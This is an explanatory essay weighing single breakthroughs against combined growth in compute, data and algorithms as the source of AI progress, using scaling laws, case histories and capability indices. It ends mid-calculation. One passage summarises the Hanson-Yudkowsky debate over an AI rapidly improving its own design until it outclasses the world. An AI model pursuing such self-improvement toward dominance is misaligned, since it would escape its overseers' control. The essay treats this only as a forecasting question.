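# Does AI progress come from one breakthrough or from data, algorithms and compute together?

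## What are the inputs to AI progress, and what would a single breakthrough look like?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since the early 2010s because developers have used more computing power, better training data and better algorithms. Researchers broadly agree on these inputs but disagree about how much each contributed, whether a handful of ideas accounted for most of the gains, and whether a company or country could still win the competition over AI with a single breakthrough. A government that expects such a breakthrough has reason to pool money, chips and scientists in one secret programme, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. If it instead expects gradual progress from several inputs, it will want to know which of them it can secure for itself or keep from others.

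### How developers train a model

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). Training sets these numbers automatically. A language model's parameters start at random values. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can produce fluent text. It has also learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, because these help it predict the next token.

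This long first run, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed. Developers then refine the model on narrower material in post-training, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. Post-training has supplied a growing share of recent gains, as has letting a model calculate for longer before it answers.

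### Compute, data and algorithms

Computer scientists have long divided machine learning into three parts. Ben Buchanan's *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (2020) gave the division its popular name and summarised it for policymakers: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the paper, illustrated the triad with GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. GPT-3 is still a convenient example because OpenAI disclosed so much about it.

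Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Data is the material that a model trains on. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words for GPT-3, then discarded much of the text and kept about 540 gigabytes. Filtering data matters as much as collecting it, because quality matters as well as quantity. Developers now also train models on synthetic data, which other programs generate.

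Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that trains it, leaving aside the data and the hardware. The standard example is the transformer, a network design of 2017. Its "attention" mechanism works out which earlier words matter most for interpreting the current one. A better algorithm can show up as a new ability or simply as a smaller bill. Bengio and colleagues point to GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 and which nevertheless scores higher on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. (Better data may have helped there too.)

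Training compute, datasets and algorithmic efficiency have all grown quickly at the same time. Bengio and colleagues report that, for the models that use the most compute, training compute has grown about fivefold a year and datasets about 2.5-fold. They also cite a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved two- to sixfold a year. Because all three grew together, it is hard to tell from the historical record alone how much each contributed to AI progress.

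### From inputs to performance

A rule of thumb connects the size of a model and the quantity of its data to the compute that pretraining needs:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. Passing one token through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, another 4N. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives

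C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP,

almost exactly the figure that OpenAI reported. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, by the account of Bengio and colleagues, or more than 300 times as much. The rule leaves out the compute that a model consumes when people use it, and for designs that activate only some of their parameters on each token, N has to mean the active ones.

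Spending more compute lowers a model's error, and it does so regularly enough for researchers to write down a formula. A scaling law is such a formula: it predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Researchers obtain one by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained over 400 of them for a well-known version of 2022:

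L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the average error in predicting the next token. The 1.69 is a floor, because no model can predict exactly what a person will write next. The middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last term is the penalty for having too little data. For GPT-3, these penalties are about 0.06 and 0.25, which gives a total error of 2.00. If OpenAI had made the model infinitely large but used the same text, the error would have fallen only to 1.94. Training the model at its original size on ten times as much text would have lowered the error to about 1.88, but by C ≈ 6ND it would also have required ten times the compute. A 2024 re-fit of the same experiments produced different constants, so the decimals here are unreliable. The form of the law held, however, and it implies that increasing one input while the other stays fixed reduces the error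 by less and less.

Returns shrink even when developers spend more on every input. In a separate analysis, CSET reported that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A $1 billion budget would have raised it to only about 80%. Yet record pass rates had already beaten those projections because people had found better ways to use existing models.

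Improvements in methods have no natural unit, so researchers measure them in compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a developer needs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score with last year's methods and 2 × 10²⁴ with this year's, the compute-equivalent gain is 4. If the developer still uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new methods, the resulting model should perform like one trained with 4 × 8 × 10²⁴ = 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old ones. This larger number is the effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods.

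Many papers confusingly call the whole yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these trends, notes in a newsletter essay that better data accounts for some of that fall, perhaps most of it, so the usual name is "probably a bit of a misnomer". "Software progress" is the safer term for the whole fall, with "algorithmic progress" reserved for the part that comes from algorithms alone.

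### A few deep insights or many small ones

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether a single AI could improve its own design so fast that it outclassed the rest of the world within weeks or even hours ("foom"). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their long exchange of blog posts. Much of the argument depended on how much a single insight can be worth, a question that also applies to any other contest in AI, such as a race between countries. The two men had been discussing it for a decade. In *Re: Singularity*, a mailing-list message of September 1998, Yudkowsky was already defending the importance of large insights with the example of general relativity, whose core idea fits into two sentences.

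Yudkowsky believed that few insights were missing. He put the number at about ten, and once allowed that one or two important ones might be enough, according to passages from his debate with Hanson collected in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post. Part of his evidence was that humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, yet only humans do science. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) called this a light hint that a few final changes to a mind's design can transform what it can do. He also thought that hardware was far ahead of theory. If people already owned computers fast enough for high-grade thought and lacked only the right program, finding that program would cause a sudden jump in capability. He roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's. He expected improvements to stay with whoever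 made them, since every AI project at the time had its own incompatible design.

Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who grasped in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before anyone else had them. If a few early insights were enough for dominance, Engelbart's team should have come close, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights on top of the key ones, and that these accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was special about AI, because an AI's improvements feed back into the system making them, while a better mouse does not make its inventor much better at inventing.

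When the two met for a live debate three years later, Hanson said their disagreement came down to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights are. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) argued that the fast scenario requires one team to find an insight so powerful that its AI then searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams together, even though those teams share their results. He thought this very unlikely. He argued that studies of innovation attribute most of the value to many small improvements, and that successes in AI had mostly come when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power. He attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to language and accumulated culture, which he thought required no special brain design.

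*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the two men by whose followers would have been more surprised by the 15 years after their debate. Hanson did better on compute, which proved indispensable, and on copying, since the field converged on a few shared designs and an improvement to one system usually helps others. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson had considered promising and that modern language models have surpassed. The number of insights was hardest to judge. The post leans towards Hanson and cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who described GPT-4 as GPT-3 plus a hundred little improvements. A reader objected that the main difference between the two models was much more compute, and bet that a simple system with at most two new insights would soon match GPT-4. Both descriptions are compatible with what OpenAI had made public. Because people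 can count insights almost any way they like, it makes sense to look for predictions that don't depend on counting them.

### What each picture predicts

Compute-equivalent gain allows a better test. Suppose a decade of research cuts the compute needed for a fixed level of performance a thousandfold. If progress comes mainly from one breakthrough, a single change might account for a factor of 500, and everything else together for a factor of 2. If progress comes from many contributions, ten changes might each account for a factor of 2, for a combined factor of 1,024. Hanson called the single-breakthrough case "lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices.

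A large gain gives a developer a lasting lead only if rivals can't quickly copy the breakthrough behind it. People who believe in a decisive breakthrough should therefore expect a long gap between the first developer to reach a new capability and the next, while people who believe in the joint effect of compute, data and algorithms should expect a short one. On the second view, competitors already have most of the ingredients and can get the rest from publications, from staff who change jobs, or from the product itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that such "info leaks" narrow the distance between the best competitor and the others, but they disagreed about how much would leak.

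The two views also differ on scale. If progress comes from one decisive idea, that idea should work for any developer who has it, even one with few chips. Yudkowsky's human-level mind on a desktop computer is the extreme version of this view. If the inputs depend on one another, the same idea should do little for a developer without compute, and a developer with enormous compute but little data should stall, much as the infinitely large GPT-3 does in the scaling law above.

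These features don't always occur together. A large idea can provide most of its benefit only at large scale. Its compute-equivalent gain might be 2 for a university laboratory and 20 for a company that trains with a thousand times the compute. Such an idea would be a real breakthrough but a poor investment for a country without chips. If a large idea is easy to copy, its discoverer may get little more than a head start. Conversely, a company that keeps several hundred small improvements secret may hold a lead that no rival can close by reproducing any one of them.

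## Did the landmark advances come from single ideas?

Four advances are the strongest candidates for breakthroughs: AlexNet, which transformed image recognition in 2012; the transformer, introduced in 2017; GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020; and the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Whether each came from a single idea depends on how much that idea would have achieved on old computers or with little data.

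### AlexNet

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. AlexNet, a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, got 15.3% of the pictures wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it can detect a pattern wherever it appears.

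Most of this was old. Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989, using the same basic training procedure. The Toronto group added some newer refinements, including ReLU and dropout. ReLU, a simpler rule for computing each artificial neuron's output, made training several times faster. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them.

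Data and compute had changed far more than the algorithm. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, while LeCun's team had 7,291 small images of digits in 1989. Training AlexNet took two gaming graphics cards five or six days and about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 1989 run took a workstation three days and roughly 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, some seven million times less. At the workstation's speed, training AlexNet would have taken about 60,000 years. AlexNet also had 60 million parameters, so if it had been trained on only a few thousand photographs, it would have memorised them and failed on new ones, however fast the chips.

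In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Andrej Karpathy (2022), a founding member of OpenAI who then led AI at Tesla, gave most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to the people who built the tools for collecting and checking ImageNet's labels. He described the Toronto team's work as the "final assembly" and saw tens of thousands of small eureka moments that nobody remembers, rather than a single one. LeCun (2019) similarly held in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

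In *Deep Learning* (2019), Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, traces many of the ideas that set off the later revolution to less than twelve months in 1990 and 1991 at his own laboratory in Munich. He has an obvious stake in that chronology, and other researchers dispute parts of it. But the earlier the ideas came, the harder it is to explain why they achieved so little for two decades, unless something else was missing.

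### What modern methods would have gained in 1989

Karpathy also tested this in 2022 by rebuilding LeCun's digit reader and improving it step by step with newer methods, without changing the network's size. The original team had reported 102 errors on 2,007 test images. Before the improvements, Karpathy's copy made 82 errors and trained in 90 seconds on a laptop.

| Methods | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test images |
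|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods, as rebuilt | 7,291 | 82 |
| Plus a modern loss function | 7,291 | 87 |
| Plus a modern optimiser | 7,291 | 72 |
| Plus shifted copies of the images | 7,291 | 43 |
| Plus dropout and ReLU | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 methods with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the modern methods with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

(The loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters.)

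33 years of ideas cut the errors by about 60% on the original data and with the original small network, compared with 34% from using seven times as much data with the old methods. Several ideas contributed to the 60%. The biggest improvement came from shifting each training image by up to one pixel in various directions, which in effect creates extra data. Together, the changes nearly quadrupled the training time, so the 1989 workstation would have needed almost twelve days instead of three.

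After that Karpathy ran out of ideas that helped. Several well-known later inventions, such as the "residual connections" that let signals skip layers, help mainly in much larger networks. He concluded that someone who took modern ideas back to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

The experiment has weaknesses. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy simulated them by shrinking pictures from a later collection. With so few test images, the difference between 32 errors and 24 could be luck. He also knew in advance which methods had worked, and he could see the test results as he tried them, both of which make the modern methods look better. Even with these advantages, all those ideas together produced only a better digit reader, not a system comparable to AlexNet.

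### The transformer

Before 2017, most language programs used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Each step has to wait for the previous one, so these networks make poor use of graphics chips, which can do thousands of calculations at once. Machine translation researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks in 2014. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the recurrence and relied on attention to connect the words.

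In a transformer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. For a whole passage,

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of each query, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. The formula consists mainly of two large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do extremely well. During training the network can therefore process every word of a passage at the same time.

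The transformer was a real and fairly compact algorithmic advance, but much of its value came from how well it suited graphics processors. The first transformers trained on eight of these chips for at most three and a half days. On a 1990s computer with one processor, being able to handle all the words at once would have helped much less, and comparing every word with every other one would have been a burden.

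The transformer also needs data. Karpathy tried one on the 1989 digits, shrunk to match the original network's size, and could not get it to perform as well as the convolutional design. Google researchers found the same pattern in 2020 with a transformer for images. When they trained it on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. Only with far larger collections, up to 300 million photographs, did it overtake them. A convolutional network has some knowledge of images built into its design, while a transformer has to learn it from examples. (With text, later experiments found that the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grows with scale.)

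### GPT-3

Of the landmark advances, GPT-3 comes closest to having no new algorithm. OpenAI changed little from GPT-2, its 2019 model, except the scale. The number of parameters rose from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. According to estimates published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, training compute rose from about 1.9 × 10²¹ to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of roughly 160. GPT-3 was also trained on much more text.

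Surprisingly, the larger GPT-3 could often answer correctly when a user put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, with no further training. OpenAI trained eight versions of different sizes on the same amount of text. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time. The full model got nearly all of them right, along with about 80% of three-digit additions. The design and the data were the same, so the difference came from size and the compute it required.

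GPT-3 still relied on an idea. Earlier in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws for language models, which gave the company a reason to spend millions of dollars on one training run. A university group could read the same paper but would have needed a much larger budget to act on it.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. It writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, trying different approaches and correcting mistakes. OpenAI said it had trained this behaviour by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a system for good results instead of showing it what to write. OpenAI kept the details secret, but DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025, along with its own model, R1, which performed about as well as o1.

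DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model, V3, and gave it mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, and each attempt received a reward r, mostly for a correct result. DeepSeek's program then calculated an advantage for each attempt:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

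Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. It then repeats the process thousands of times on other problems.

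DeepSeek first tried only this, with no examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to recheck its steps, although nobody had shown it how. But the text was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

The full R1 recipe had four stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Next it used the resulting model to generate more solutions, kept the good ones, and trained the original V3 on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them from other tasks such as writing. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning again, for both reasoning and general helpfulness.

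Almost none of these parts was new. Researchers had used closely related reinforcement learning methods since the early 1990s, and in 2022 Google researchers had shown that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps. The formula may explain why nobody got such results earlier. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, so the method works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes. V3 could do so because DeepSeek had first trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

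DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which then solved 47% of the same contest problems. When DeepSeek instead trained that smaller model on R1's own solutions, a technique known as distillation, it solved about 73%. Reinforcement learning helped the smaller model considerably, but distillation from a stronger model helped it much more.

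Given a good model to start from, however, the idea took relatively little compute to apply. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's reasoning training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, adding 18% to the compute already used for V3. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all its gains for 18 months came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If their outside account, which is not a disclosure by OpenAI, is right, a new training method produced large advances without a larger pretraining run, though it still required a growing supply of compute and training problems.

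### New ideas or new data?

The same history supports a different theory, that the ideas matter mainly because they let models learn from something new. Freethink's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI* makes this case with a slightly different list of landmarks. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, and transformers learned from text on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned language models into helpful chatbots, used people's judgements about which answers were better. Reasoning models learn from "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer. Each landmark was the first to use its source at scale, and developers then rushed to gather more of the same.

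On this theory, the particular algorithm is replaceable, and without AlexNet some other design would have learned from ImageNet. As evidence, the essay describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a quite different kind of network, until it matched a transformer trained on the same data. The essay suggests that a dataset contains only so much to learn, and that any good method will eventually extract it.

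The cost of reasoning data fits this account well. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but Kourabi and Patel report that developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. They write that a working imitation of a single website, on which a model can practise clicking and typing, often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. They also describe a public project that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

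But new data can't be the whole explanation. Every team in the 2012 contest had the same photographs, and the runner-up still made over 70% more errors than AlexNet. The web was full of text for years before anyone built GPT-3. Calculators and compilers are even older, but they were no use for training language models until somebody found a way to turn their results into a training signal. The state-space researchers were looking for a second way to get a result the transformer had already reached, which is much easier than finding the first.

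The ideas seem to have determined when a source of data became useful, and many designs might have worked once people knew what to look for. The inventor therefore mattered for timing, but was probably not the only person who could have made the advance.

### Do measured capabilities jump?

All these histories involve some judgement about what counts as new. Performance measurements provide a separate check, because a decisive breakthrough should produce a sudden change in the trend.

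In a 2020 study, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden advances in almost forty historical technology trends. It measured each advance by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten clear cases of at least a century of progress at once. The most dramatic was the first nuclear weapons, which increased explosive power per kilogram by as much as thousands of years of earlier progress would have. Another was a superconducting material discovered in 1987 that worked at far higher temperatures than earlier ones.

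Such jumps do happen, but they seem to be rare. AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain them, so its ten cases overstate how common they are. Not all ten came from new ideas. The steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge made the list largely because their builders made a familiar thing far bigger than anyone had before, and GPT-3 can reasonably be described the same way.

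AlexNet is not on AI Impacts' list. The winning error in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet then cut it to 15.3%. That last drop would have taken a little over four years at the earlier pace. Two contests are a weak basis for a trend, but AlexNet would have needed a far larger improvement to reach even AI Impacts' lower threshold of ten years.

Recent language models are harder to compare, because new ones soon score close to 100% on old tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents one solution, a single scale built from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. The method resembles the one that psychologists use to compare people who sat different exams. It assumes that a model with ability θ will score about

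1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

on a benchmark with difficulty b, where a describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, and Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

The best score on this index began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 17 record-setting models. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date it began. Still, some acceleration is likely, because the two-line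 model scored better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of resamples, depending on the statistical criterion.

### Did reasoning models cause the acceleration?

The best estimate for the bend is five months before OpenAI previewed o1, and even the interval around that estimate ends a few weeks before the preview. The fitting method can explain why the bend appears so early. It forces the two trend lines to meet, and if capability jumps and then climbs more steeply, they meet before the jump.

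Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removes that restriction and compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later results best. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, nearly 5 points above the other. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in about February 2024, close to the bend in the earlier analysis.

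DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a more controlled comparison, because R1 is V3 with reasoning training added. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. Their confidence intervals do not overlap. At the rate non-reasoning models were improving, the frontier would have taken about a year to gain those 6.6 points.

This is good evidence that the method caused a jump, but weaker evidence that it caused the steeper trend that followed. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers both used more reinforcement learning and let models calculate for longer before answering. The analysis also counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so it has no comparison group to show how fast ordinary models would have improved.

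The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of those tasks and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. The fourth measure also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

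A more basic objection concerns the scale itself. *General capability*, a forum essay about measuring AI, compares the index to IQ: the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If nobody knows whether one point means the same at 130 and at 150, a steeper line might reflect the units. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more tangible measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That measure sped up in 2024 too, by about 40% in Epoch AI's estimate, so the acceleration probably isn't just a quirk of the index. (It also consists largely of programming tasks, which limits how much independent support it gives.)

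Whether this was a breakthrough depends on whether one looks at the initial jump or the steeper slope that followed. The jump of nearly 5 points equalled about nine months of progress at the older rate, which is impressive for one training method but tiny beside the century-long leaps in AI Impacts' study. The steeper slope has mattered more. By June 2026 the best model on Epoch AI's chart had reached 162.5, while the non-reasoning trend would have been near 144 if it had continued.

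But sustaining a rate of improvement requires spending every year. Reinforcement learning started from a small base and grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it used about a tenth as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, while a launch slide for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, implied an equal amount. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, it can't keep growing faster than the whole budget. A developer who had discovered the method in 2024 and then stopped buying chips and practice problems would probably have kept the nine-month jump but missed most of the later gains.

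## How much of the gain comes from compute?

Researchers estimate how much of AI's progress came from compute by statistically comparing models that differ in size, training data and release date. They rely on statistics because no developer has run the ideal experiment, which would be to freeze computing budgets for a decade and see how much AI improved through better methods and data alone.

### A scaling law with a clock

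Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the founding estimate for language models. They gathered test results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, all scored on how well they predicted the next token in standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They then took the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted at DeepMind and let its penalties shrink as the years passed:

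L = (A/N^α) e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

As before, L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The new constants a and b describe how fast each penalty falls when nobody adds parameters or data. (Ho and colleagues left out the floor, which they could not estimate well from their models.)

A model from a later year therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Its effective parameters double every (α/a) ln 2 years and its effective data every (β/b) ln 2 years. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates add up:

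1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

where T is the doubling time for effective compute. If effective parameters doubled every two years and effective data every year, for example, effective compute would double every eight months.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the same compute went about 2.7 times as far each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3 times. They compared about 90 versions of their formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, with a wider interval.

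From 2014 to 2023, this rate would multiply effective compute about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold. The combined increase is about 22 billion-fold, and actual compute accounts for 58% of it on a logarithmic scale. But no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving close to 22,000-fold, so that figure extrapolates well beyond the comparisons it is based on.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, but the interval for the gain runs from 3 to 46.

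### Why the shares depend on the accounting

When inputs multiply, compute's percentage share of the gain depends on how one divides the credit. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute as before and methods that are 10 times as efficient. Effective compute rises from 1 to 1,000, a gain of 999. If the developer adds the compute first, effective compute goes from 1 to 100, so compute gets credit for 99 of the 999, or 10%. If the better methods come first, effective compute goes from 1 to 10 and then from 10 to 1,000, so compute gets credit for 990, or 99%. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is two thirds in either order.

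Ho and colleagues dealt with this by calculating Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They took an old model and a new one, switched the inputs from old values to new one at a time, and noted how much the predicted error fell at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of switching. In the example above, compute would get 54.5%. The method is fair in that it treats every input alike, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened without the extra chips.

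The results for three pairs of models were as follows. An LSTM is an improved kind of recurrent network.

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

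Ho and colleagues add the first two percentages and call the sum compute scaling. Across all their pairs, it accounts for between about 60% and 95% of the improvement, which leaves 5–40% for algorithms. Adding them is partly reasonable, since a developer needs compute to process more text. But if data counts as a separate input, compute's share is smaller. Of the 81% they attribute to compute between 2012 and GPT-3, 32 points came with a larger supply of text, which chips alone would not have provided.

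The last column also combines gains from better algorithms with gains from better training text. Either can help a model learn more from each token, and the formula cannot separate them. The formula also leaves out post-training. That omission matters little for a study that ends in 2023, but it matters a great deal to anyone who applies the study's percentages to reasoning models.

### Do some developers get more from their compute?

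The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

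On the left, y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The formula converts it into log-odds, which are 0 for a score of 50% and rise without limit as the score approaches 100%. On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is training compute. The term δ_t takes one value for each of three release periods and captures progress that all developers shared. The term ν_j takes one value for each major developer and represents its "secret sauce", in which Mertens and colleagues include private datasets, distillation from stronger models and engineering skill. The term ε_i is the remainder for each individual model.

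They estimated β_c at 0.79, so ten times the compute lifts a model from a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by β_c turns it into an equivalent amount of compute. For the last release period δ_t is 0.692, which gives

10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in late 2024 could thus match a score from early 2023 with 7.5 times less compute, thanks to shared progress.

That estimate is less reliable than it looks. The middle period's value, 0.702, is slightly higher than the last period's, so all the shared improvement seems to have come by mid-2024. When Mertens and colleagues restricted the sample to 122 models from major developers, the estimate fell to the equivalent of about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

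The differences between developers were larger. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of their compute as the small baseline developers, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. The estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is roughly tenfold, but it is based on so few models and such uncertain compute figures that they could easily have no advantage. The firm evidence for proprietary advantages therefore comes mainly from companies that were good at making small models, and it is weak for the companies usually suspected of having them. Efficiency varied almost as much within one developer's range, where the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth.

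Mertens and colleagues report three shares for compute. The first is 32% of the variation among all 809 models, many of which are small and specialised. The second is compute's share of the best model's score, which was 77% in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and 88% in the last (GPT-4.5). Their headline figure of 80–90% comes from this second share. The third is compute's share of the improvement between those two models, which is more than 100%. The total gain was 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own advantages 0.3, while GPT-4.5's individual term subtracted 1.3.

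### Checking the 5,000-fold increase

The frontier result depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Mertens and colleagues say that training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. Llama 2 70B is easy to verify. Meta trained 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, so

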